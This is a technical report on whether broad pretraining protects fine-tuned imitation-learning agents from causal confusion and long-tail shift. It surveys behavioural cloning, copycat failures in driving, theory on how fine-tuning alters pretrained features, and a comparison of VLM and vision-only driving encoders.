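# Whether broad pretraining protects fine-tuned agents from causal confusion and long-tail shift

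## What are causal confusion and long-tail shift?

Causal confusion and long-tail shift are two ways a machine that has learned a task by imitation can fail once it acts on its own. In causal confusion, the machine bases its actions on something that accompanied the expert's action in the recorded examples but did not cause it. Long-tail shift is the move from common situations to rare ones that the examples barely cover or leave out.

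Both problems are older than today's large AI models. They have become pressing again because engineers now build many driving systems, robots and software agents by taking a model trained on a vast body of web text and images and training it further on a small set of demonstrations. They hope the model has already learned enough about the world to avoid both failures. It might well avoid only one, so the two need separate explanations.

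### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning. Someone records what the expert observed at each step, $o_i$, and what the expert did, $a_i$. A policy $\pi_\theta$ is a function, nowadays a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that gives each possible action a probability in the light of an observation. Training looks for the parameters that make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible:

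$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

This sum doesn't depend on why the expert acted. A feature of the observation that helps predict $a_i$ raises the score equally whether it is the reason for the action or a consequence of it. As Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) note in *GABRIL*, behavioural cloning has no explicit mechanism to make a policy rely only on causal factors. This often does little harm to a photo classifier, because the photos it later classifies tend to have the same correlations as its training photos. It does more harm to an imitating policy, because the policy's actions help determine what it observes next.

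### The dashboard light

The standard illustration, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from video. One receives the view through the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same video with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one with the mask drives properly on the road. The other has learned to brake when the indicator is on. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can fit them without relying much on whether a pedestrian is in front of the car. Later work calls this kind of indicator a spurious cue. The rule "brake when the light is on" is a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training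 data but fails when the cue no longer predicts the correct action.

Giving a policy more input can make it perform worse. To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations for several Atari games and two simple control tasks (MountainCar, in which a car must rock its way up a hill, and Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot). Only one policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. The policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better than the other policy but played worse.

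They take their driving evidence from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's own past positions. The policy with the history predicted the expert's actions better, but it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and collided about twice as often (6.49 against 3.38). The results varied widely, particularly for collisions, but the pattern matches the controlled tests.

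De Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which inputs cause the expert's actions. With $n$ input features, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They train a single network that can act under any of these sets, by hiding random subsets of the features during training. Then they either run the resulting policies and keep the set that earns the most reward, or ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. Running the policies fixed the problem on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. Asking the expert helped on those two tasks but was ineffective on Atari. The method also needs inputs that split cleanly into separate features, and camera images don't.

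Both versions of the remedy require something beyond the recordings, because passive observation cannot in general determine what causes what. If only a fixed set of demonstrations is available, the missing information has to come from another source, and a pretrained model is one candidate.

### Copying the last action

In driving research, the most persistent form of causal confusion has come from the car's own recent behaviour. This is harder to hide than dashboard lights, which can easily be covered, because a driver needs some of it to judge how fast things are moving, which a single image does not show.

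Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA on an image and the car's current speed. Some cars stopped and did not start again. They called this the inertia problem: in the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary for the next moment, so low speed becomes a cue for not accelerating. When they compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, the share of episodes that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of data, and in most scenarios the best policy was trained on only 10 hours. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image helped considerably, though some cars still stalled.

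*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named the general version the copycat problem. A policy that receives several past frames can infer the expert's last action from them and repeat it. In all six simulated robot tasks tested, past actions alone predicted the next action better for the cloned policies than for the experts they imitated.

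A small calculation shows why training drifts this way. Suppose an expert driver repeats the previous action in 95% of steps. A policy that always copies the last action then matches the expert in 950 of 1,000 recorded steps without using any information about the road. A second policy responds properly to lights and pedestrians but differs from the expert in 60 scattered steps, perhaps by braking a moment early. It scores 94%, so training favours the copier. But once the copier has braked at a red light, it keeps braking and never moves off, even when the light turns green. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal this problem, because they come from the same expert and the copier scores 95% on them too.

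In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that imitation learning favors copying the previous action when the share of steps at which the expert's action changes is smaller than the imitation error of the policy that would drive best. They call the argument less than fully rigorous, but the driving data fit it. In the hardest CARLA traffic, a policy with one frame and the current speed completed 42.7% of test routes, while a policy that also had past frames completed 33.0%. Without the speed reading, the single-frame policy completed 9.2% and the history-based policy 25.7%. The history therefore contains useful information, but plain cloning uses the wrong part of it. Giving extra weight to the steps where the expert's action changes raised the history-based policy's completion rate to 43.4% with the speed reading and 36.8% without it.

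In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) give the most direct evidence that policies copy their previous action. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy correctly kept driving, and replaced the past frames with repeats of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The policy stopped in 40.9% of these cases, even though the road ahead was unchanged. A network they designed to filter out the previous action stopped in 16.2%.

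### How small errors grow

A copied action matters more because mistakes can compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visited. One error can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to err again. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the policy would make one mistake on average if errors didn't compound, but in the worst case it makes 100, a mistake at every step. A cloned policy can therefore move itself from situations like those in the training data (in-distribution) to unfamiliar ones (out-of-distribution).

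Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Under suitable conditions, this reduces the growth in mistakes from quadratic to linear. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. Later theoretical results are less encouraging for continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the compounding of errors as more benign for discrete actions, such as picking a word or a button.

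Some researchers think this fully explains the failure and that causality is a distraction. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reply directly to de Haan and colleagues in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They point out that the learner in the 2019 experiments could observe every relevant variable, so there was no hidden common cause in the strict sense. With unlimited data covering every state, plain cloning would recover the expert's policy. They attribute the failure to a feedback loop in which the policy brakes by mistake, the braking becomes an input at the next step, and the policy brakes again. The loop can start when data is limited or the network is unable to represent the expert's policy.

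They seem to be right about the toy tasks. They also concede that no amount of data fixes the failure when the expert acts on information the learner lacks, which is the case in much real imitation learning. For example, the scripted CARLA expert reads the exact positions of other cars and pedestrians from the simulator, while the learner gets only a camera image. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites later theory that when the expert has privileged information, methods that learn only from recordings come to rely on the confounded features. In both cases, the policy relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions well but stops being reliable once the policy is in control.

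### Long-tail shift

In long-tail shift, a policy meets rare events that its training data lacked. This can happen without a misleading cue or an earlier mistake by the policy. Codevilla and colleagues observe that most real driving consists of a few simple behaviours plus a heavy tail of reactions to rare events. Each kind of event is improbable, but there are so many kinds that a car on the road long enough will meet some it wasn't trained on.

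In long-tail shift, an agent meets a rare situation for which its demonstrations offer no rule, good or bad. A car whose demonstrations contain thousands of ordinary stops but no mattress lying across the lane may encounter one. A kitchen robot that has practised on upright cups may find one on its side in a sink full of water. A software agent trained on recordings of people booking flights may reach a page that asks for a document no recorded traveller had to supply.

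Causal confusion can affect the same three systems, but here the demonstrations cover the situation amply and support the wrong rule. The car uses the dashboard light to decide when to brake, even on an ordinary street. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose demonstrations always show a bowl beside the cup. The robot may learn to go to the bowl, and then it cannot make coffee once someone takes the bowl away. The booking agent might always choose the first flight in the list because the cheapest one happened to come first in every recording.

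Causal confusion comes from misleading correlations in the training data, while long-tail shift comes from situations the data rarely or never cover. More recordings of the same kind strengthen a misleading correlation, as happened with the stalled cars, but even a handful of relevant examples may help with a rare event. A policy can fail in a new scene for either reason, so the failure doesn't show which problem it has. A crossed test separates the two by pairing a task with the cue that accompanied a *different* task in training. Only the pairing is new, so the policy's choice shows whether it follows the task or the cue.

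### Pretrained models and what engineers build on them

Broad pretraining means training a model on very large and varied data, mostly web text and images, before adapting it to a task. A language model, for example, learns a great deal about the world by learning to predict the next fragment of text. Driving research has long used narrower pretraining. Codevilla and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as did Wen and colleagues in their 2021 study. This pretraining made results more consistent between training runs, but the cars still stalled. Whether far broader pretraining does better is a separate question.

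Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for one task or domain. For agents, the data are often demonstrations and the method is often behavioural cloning. The formula above then applies unchanged, and pretraining changes only the parameters from which the search begins. For a language agent, the demonstrations are recorded sequences of observations and actions, such as web pages and clicks, and the procedure is called trajectory fine-tuning.

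A vision-language model (VLM) is pretrained on images and text and answers in text. Its image encoder cuts a picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words, so the VLM can process the picture and a question as one sequence. Given a photo of a street and the question "Is it safe to turn right?", the VLM writes a reply.

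A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM fine-tuned to output robot actions or driving trajectories. The pretrained VLM is called the backbone. The model still takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", often along with the arm's current position or the car's recent motion. Two methods of producing movements are common. In the first, engineers divide the range of each movement (forward, sideways, grip and so on) into small intervals and assign each interval a token. The model outputs these tokens as it would output words, and a simple program converts them into motor commands. In the second, an additional network takes the backbone's internal state as input and directly produces a short sequence of continuous movements. The robot carries out some or all of these movements, takes new images and repeats the cycle. Driving versions usually output the positions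 the car should reach over the next few seconds.

Models can still learn the old shortcuts from these inputs. A driving VLA that receives its ego history (its recent positions, speed and heading) has the same kind of cue that stalled the cars in CARLA, and a language agent's context includes its earlier actions. Robots can pick up subtler cues. In a fast-food packing task in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the human operator always packed one of them first. A single remaining burger therefore meant that the first step was complete. In varied versions of the task, VLAs skipped the burger they should have packed and reached for the fries.

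## Why might broad pretraining protect an agent, and why might it not?

Pretraining changes only the starting point of behavioural cloning, so any protection has to come from what the pretrained parameters already contain. The main reason to doubt that protection is that this content may matter less once training rewards whatever predicts the expert's actions.

### What pretraining could add

If a robot's demonstrations always show a bowl beside the cup, a network trained from scratch may never form separate features for the two objects, because it has to learn its visual features from those recordings. Web images include cups without bowls and bowls without cups, often with captions that name them. A VLM can therefore start fine-tuning with a feature for the cup and a link between that feature and the word "cup" in the instruction, neither of which the demonstrations alone could have taught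 it.

Pretraining data also cover rare situations, such as web pictures of mattresses on motorways and cups lying in sinks. If the backbone represents a mattress much as it represents other obstacles, a fine-tuned driving model may brake for a mattress even if no demonstration included one. This works only if the rare situation shares features with a common one that calls for the same action.

Finally, text describes causes directly. People write that a brake light comes on because the driver brakes, and they report experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that data a learner receives passively may record someone else's experiments, so a model trained on it may learn more than correlations, contrary to a standard objection.

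Their formal argument starts with a system of several variables whose causal links the learner does not know. In the demonstrations, an expert sets each variable in turn, observes the effects and uses the results to reach a goal. A learner that clones this behaviour acquires a routine for experimenting. When it runs the routine on a new system, its observations give it the information it needs to work out the links. The argument assumes that the learner can intervene once deployed and that the demonstrated experiments are sufficient to reveal the structure. It also assumes that the network can generalize from the results of new experiments to the right action, which only a test can settle.

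Lampinen and colleagues tested a cloned agent on systems of five variables, A to E. In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

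Another of their experiments bears more directly on causal confusion. An agent had to pick up an object that stood out in colour, shape and texture, so it could not tell from the reward which property mattered. Some agents also learned to predict written explanations that mentioned shape. In later tests, where a different object stood out in each property, these agents tended to choose the one with the unusual shape, while agents trained on explanations about texture went by texture. The 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla did something similar without fine-tuning, using four worked examples in its prompt. It generalized to a property that had never been the relevant one in the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

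This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that pretraining protects a fine-tuned agent. Recordings of competent drivers contain few experiments, and a car approaching a pedestrian can't try out the alternatives. The explanations that helped were about the task at hand, and web text doesn't contain explanations of a particular robot dataset's quirks. Chinchilla's weights also stayed fixed, so the result shows what pretraining can supply but not whether it survives further training. Lampinen and colleagues warn that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners.

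### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) make a more ambitious argument in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe an environment as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution given its causes. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or shifting it. The agent is told which change has occurred and must choose a policy without retraining. Its regret, $\delta$, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

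Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the whole causal network behind the agent's utility. In the proof, one queries the agent under two interventions mixed in varying proportions and notes the proportion at which the best decision switches. These switching points determine the network's probabilities, and enough of them also determine its arrows. If the agent is imperfect, the recovered network is approximate, with an error that grows linearly in $\delta$ for small $\delta$. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to derive policies with low regret.

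The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with local changes to every variable in its environment. Telling the agent what has changed makes its task easier, which strengthens the result, because the agent would still need the same knowledge without this help. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This excludes driving and most robotics, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without this restriction. Agents that cope with fewer kinds of change may need less causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that the degree of causal knowledge required depends on the ability, such as handling new domains or new tasks.

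The theorem shows that an agent that is already robust has learned a causal model, not that training on broad data produces a robust agent. Richens and Everitt think that training across many domains creates an incentive to learn causal structure, but they add that the incentive is useless if the training data cannot identify that structure. Recordings of braking and dashboard lights cannot identify it.

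Pretraining may supply what the recordings lack, but the theorem is about the policy that acts. A backbone could contain an excellent causal model that the fine-tuned policy doesn't use.

### A two-feature example

A model with two weights shows what fine-tuning does to a pretrained preference. Let $y$ be how hard the expert brakes, $x_1$ the hazard ahead (the cause) and $x_2$ the dashboard light (the cue). The policy predicts

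$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

In the demonstrations, the cause $x_1$ and the cue $x_2$ both equal $y$. The prediction is $(w_1 + w_2)\,y$, so any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly. The error changes equally with each weight, so gradient descent moves both by the same amount. From an untrained start of $(0, 0)$, it ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. If pretraining has already given the hazard a weight of 0.8, the sum is 0.2 short of 1, so each weight gains 0.1 and training ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$.

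Now suppose the cue flips sign, so that $x_2 = -y$. The model that started untrained outputs $0.5y - 0.5y = 0$, so the car doesn't brake. The model that started pretrained outputs $0.9y - 0.1y = 0.8y$, so the car brakes at 80% of the right strength.

Both weights change by the same amount at each step, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ stays constant during training. When the cue flips, the policy predicts $(w_1 - w_2)y$. The same rule applies to other starting points.

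| Start (cause, cue) | After fine-tuning | Prediction when the cue flips |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 of the target |
| (0.8, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8 of the target |

Pretraining protects a policy only if it makes the model prefer the cause of an action to a cue that merely accompanies it. A model that knows about the cause but starts with equal weight on both features does no better than an untrained one. If the cue also accompanies the action in web data, pretraining can make the policy more likely to rely on the cue.

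Networks with more layers can strengthen the effect. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a model in which each weight is the product of two trainable numbers. In the limit it analyses, fine-tuning can enlarge or shrink a feature the pretrained model already used without penalty if the feature's sign stays the same, but adding a new feature is penalised. This treats true and false inherited features alike, so in the two-feature example it would send $(0.8, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, which is complete protection, and $(0, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1)$. For a related model, *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) finds that the scale of the initial weights determines how much pretraining matters. In two of its three limiting regimes, the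 fine-tuned solution doesn't depend on the pretraining task at all.

All this assumes that cause and cue match perfectly. In practice, a camera measures the hazard imprecisely, while the dashboard light registers the driver's braking exactly. So add slight noise to the cause: $x_1 = y + e$, where $e$ is independent of $y$ and has variance $\sigma^2$. If $y$ has variance 1, the expected loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \sigma^2 w_1^2\right]$$

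Any weight on the cause now adds a little error. The only minimum is $(0, 1)$, and training to convergence reaches it from every starting point. When the cue flips, the policy predicts $-y$, the opposite of the right answer.

Pretraining still delays the policy's shift to the cue. With $\sigma = 0.1$, gradient descent corrects the sum of the two weights about 400 times as fast as it shifts weight from cause to cue. The pretrained policy first moves to roughly $(0.9, 0.1)$ and then drifts slowly towards $(0, 1)$. An engineer who stops training in between keeps most of the protection, but can't tell when to stop from the mean squared error on held-out recordings, which keeps falling from about 0.008 to zero as the policy becomes more dependent on the light.

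Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues found a similar pattern in large image classifiers in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). They measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Models pretrained on larger datasets had it during fine-tuning but lost it by convergence. This loss fits the idea of a delay, but the study doesn't show that a growing reliance on cues caused it.

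### Extrapolation and dataset bias

The noiseless example has a close counterpart in classification. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, consider a linear classifier, trained with the logistic loss, whose fine-tuning inputs all lie in a subspace $W$ of the possible inputs. They prove that gradient descent from weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

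$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the starting weights at right angles to every fine-tuning input. Pretraining can therefore change predictions only for inputs that lie at least partly outside $W$. In the noiseless example, the training inputs all lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ and the flipped input is at right angles to it, so the starting weights alone decide the prediction for the flipped input. Noise spreads the training inputs across the whole plane, so no input lies even partly outside $W$. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, derive the same two-term split for a simplified image-and-text model with squared loss.

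Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this to separate two reasons for failure. The first is poor extrapolation, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs is tested on night-time ones. They call this an out-of-support shift, because the fine-tuning distribution could not reasonably have produced the new inputs. The second is dataset bias. If 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a classifier may rely on the setting and then fail when the proportions reverse. This shift is in-support, because every new photograph could have come from the old distribution. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias. In this report's terms, it should help more with long-tail shift than with causal confusion.

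To test the rule, they altered ImageNet in four ways. For the in-support shifts, they gave images a colour tint that matched the label in training but not in testing, or changed how often each class appeared. For the out-of-support shifts, they tested on tints that were absent from training, or on upside-down images. Pretrained models gained almost no effective robustness on the in-support shifts, however strong the bias was, but gained a substantial amount on the out-of-support shifts.

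Results on natural test sets were similar but less clear. On sketches, paintings and cartoons, pretraining helped much more with images that looked unlike ImageNet photographs than with those that resembled them. On ImageNet-V2, a close replica of the original test set, the best of 55 pretrained models gained only 1.80%, although the largest had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image-text pairs. Pretraining helped little even with the less typical images in that set, perhaps because they were harder but not different in kind.

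Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment on hair colour separates the two failures most clearly. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use sex as a cue for hair colour. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the full collection was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned the same pretrained model on just 64 images of women, consisting of originals and copies with only the hair changed. This model was both accurate and robust. Networks trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach comparable accuracy, and they applied the rule they had learned less well to men. Pretraining helped the model apply the right rule to new faces, but the model had to learn that rule from the fine-tuning data.

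These are image classifiers, though, and their outputs don't change what they see next. An agent that follows a shortcut can steer itself into unfamiliar states, where pretraining might help it recover. The rule also allows some protection against cues. If a cue accompanied its task in *every* demonstration, a crossed test presents a pairing that the data doesn't contain, and the pretrained preference can matter, as in the noiseless example. If the demonstrations include a few exceptions, a pretrained model may learn more from them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on language by Tu and colleagues, who attribute pretraining's benefit against spurious correlations to better generalization from such counterexamples.

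### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning can shrink even the advantage on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers commonly attach a new output layer, or head, to a pretrained network and train everything together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can damage good features and compares it with linear probing, which trains only the head and keeps the rest of the network frozen.

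Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining has found that feature, with weights $(1, 1)$. A head $v$ multiplies the feature, and the correct value of $v$ is 1. The fine-tuning data contain only inputs with $x_2 = 0$. Linear probing trains only the head, so it sets $v$ to 1 and is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes the head and the first feature weight together, and stops when their product is 1. With very small steps, the head ends at about 0.79 and the first weight at about 1.27. The second weight stays at 1 because $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. The model is then correct when $x_2 = 0$, but predicts only about 79% of the correct value when $x_2$ is the only nonzero input.

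Stopping early doesn't help, since the head climbs from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good, the head starts with the wrong weights, and the new inputs extend outside the span of the training data, then out-of-distribution error never falls below some minimum during fine-tuning.

Their experiments on image classifiers support the theory. Averaged over the datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing in-distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate out-of-distribution (59.3% against 66.2%). Fine-tuning still did worse out-of-distribution (61.3% against 67.1%) when they chose the stopping point using the out-of-distribution test data, which an engineer could not normally do. In one dataset, of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution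 images more than those of out-of-distribution images, as the theory predicts, though the difference was modest (0.0188 against 0.0167). Linear probing lost its advantage when the out-of-distribution images closely resembled the in-distribution ones or the pretrained features were poor.

This theory roughly describes a VLA with a newly added action network. It fits less closely when a VLA outputs movements as tokens, because that model reuses the language model's output layer, although the tokens take on new meanings during fine-tuning. In either case, distortion weakens the argument from coverage, and it can occur without a misleading cue.

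### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A problem remains even if the features are intact and the model predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert doesn't know where the prize is, but it correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

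Now the model acts in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, since each has probability one half. If it picks box 1, it treats that choice as evidence that the prize is there, just as it would if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In principle, the fix is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about facts the model didn't have when it chose them.

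The error can compound over many steps. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the imitating model tries machine 3 and loses, the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own choice as evidence from the expert, which multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss. In one run of twenty rounds, the model chose machine 3 nineteen times, although machine 1 was best. Two of the three runs printed in the article settled mainly on a wrong machine. When the model treated its actions as interventions, all three runs moved towards the best one.

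This resembles the copycat problem but has a different cause, which is that the policy lacks the expert's private information. It already predicts the recordings as well as anyone could without that information, so more recordings don't help. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that imitates a stock trader who has private information. The model comes to expect a profit from whatever it buys.

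It is less clear that pretraining makes this worse. A language model learns from text that people wrote for reasons it often can't observe, then continues from its own output as though such a person had written it. But Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion is negligible when the observations reveal what the expert knew, and a backbone that can extract more from a camera image or a web page may leave less of that knowledge hidden. The findings of Lampinen and colleagues don't contradict the argument, because in their five-variable task the expert experimented in a set order and then acted on the results, so its actions carried no private information for the learner to misread.

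### What a study must compare

Several of these mechanisms can produce the same failure, so a low score in a new situation is weak evidence of what pretraining contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers have to fine-tune the same architecture on the same demonstrations, once from pretrained weights and once from untrained ones. They should compare the two at similar in-distribution performance, since a generally better policy also tends to do better on shifted data. The length of fine-tuning matters too, because a preference learned in pretraining may be visible early and gone by convergence.

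Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows what fine-tuning took away. Hwang and Cheung (2024) found in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* that image-text models pretrained on the largest datasets lost the most robustness after fine-tuning on small ones. This comparison is harder to make for agents because a VLM cannot drive or move an arm before fine-tuning. Researchers have to test its knowledge in another way, such as by asking it about the scene. A correct answer shows that the knowledge is present, but not that the policy acts on it.

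Neither comparison shows which feature the policy follows, so a crossed test, where the cue and the task disagree, is also necessary. This test needs a control where the scene is equally unfamiliar but the cue still agrees with the task. Without the control, a policy that fails because it can't recognize the objects looks the same as one that recognizes them but follows the cue.

Fine-tuning can make a pretrained model less robust and still leave it more robust than a model trained from scratch. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, full fine-tuning was almost seven points less accurate out of distribution than using a frozen backbone, but both methods beat training from scratch. So an agent that is brittle after fine-tuning may still have benefited from pretraining, since a network trained from scratch on the same data might have been even more brittle.

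## Do pretrained models drive better in rare scenes?

Driving models built on a pretrained VLM do better than vision-only models in several kinds of difficult traffic. Web pretraining may not be the reason, because most driving studies also change something else, usually the amount of driving data.

### One planner, two encoders

Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained two driving policies that differ in their encoder, the part that turns a camera image into features. One uses InternVL3-2B, a VLM with about two billion parameters, and the other uses ViT-large, an image-only network. Each encoder feeds its own copy of the same planner, a diffusion model that refines random numbers step by step into a path for the car. Both policies also receive a navigation command and the car's state.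 They learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries out paths and training favours those that score well.

The test was NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real driving. The policy plans a path from a single moment, and the benchmark simulates the car following it for four seconds while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

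$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC penalizes collisions that the car causes, and DAC penalizes leaving the drivable area. Either can reduce the score to zero. EP measures progress, TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 92 out of 100.

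The VLM policy averaged 90.80 and the ViT-large policy 88.88. Other vision-only encoders scored between 85.62 and 87.89. Two larger VLMs, with eight billion parameters each, did no better, scoring 90.4 and 90.7. A high average doesn't require a VLM, since Ang and colleagues list two planners without a language model that score 91.2 and 91.7.

The encoders matter more in the scenes where the two policies' scores differ most. In 279 scenes, the scores differed by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which usually means that one plan hit something or left the road while the other was nearly perfect. The VLM policy did better in 176 of these scenes and the vision-only policy in 103.

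| Kind of scene | VLM better | Vision-only better |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lane keeping | 37 | 55 |
| Intersections | 58 | 20 |
| Curves, merges and ramps | 23 | 15 |
| Work zones and cones | 12 | 3 |
| Narrow roads or unclear boundaries | 34 | 10 |
| Hidden road users or dense clutter | 12 | 0 |

Ang and colleagues class lane keeping as simple and everything else as complex. A language model sorted the scenes using written descriptions, and the researchers checked the labels. The VLM policy did better in 139 of the 187 complex scenes, and the vision-only policy did better in 55 of the 92 simple ones.

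Complex scenes aren't necessarily rare, though. Intersections make up 78 of the 187 scenes, and they are common in any collection of city driving. Testing for long-tail shift requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs in the fine-tuning data, and the study doesn't give those counts. Work zones are the best candidate for a rare category, but there are only 15. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would still occur about 3.5% of the time.

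Selecting scenes where the two policies disagree also leaves out every rare scene in which both fail. Under a stricter counting rule, designed to exclude wins that vary between random seeds, the policies were almost level. The VLM had 257 wins to the other policy's 253 for gaps above 0.2, and 159 to 153 for gaps above 0.5. Since only 159 of the VLM's wins with gaps above 0.5 met the stricter rule, at least 17 of its 176 wins with gaps above 0.9 didn't.

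To find out whether the policies had learned different things, Ang and colleagues trained a network to split the features just before the planner's output into shared features and features specific to each policy. They then trained new policies on different combinations. With only the shared features, a policy scored 83.0 overall and did well in 33 of the 187 complex scenes. Adding the vision-only policy's specific features raised the score to 86.1 and the number of complex scenes to 37. Adding the VLM's specific features instead gave a score of 86.9 and 86 complex scenes, and adding both sets gave 87.5 and 99 scenes.

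The two sets of features therefore help about equally overall, but the VLM's features help far more in complex scenes. Part of that difference comes from how the scenes were selected, because the policies disagreed on all 187 and the VLM had already done better in three quarters of them.

### What else could explain the VLM's advantage?

Before the experiment, the VLM had received extra training on driving images with text, but the vision-only encoder had not. To control for this, Ang and colleagues limited the VLM's extra training to NAVSIM data and gave the vision-only encoder extra training on NAVSIM images. The VLM policy then scored 90.64 and the vision-only policy 87.45, and the VLM policy still did better in 133 of the 187 complex scenes. Driving data from other collections therefore doesn't explain the VLM's advantage.

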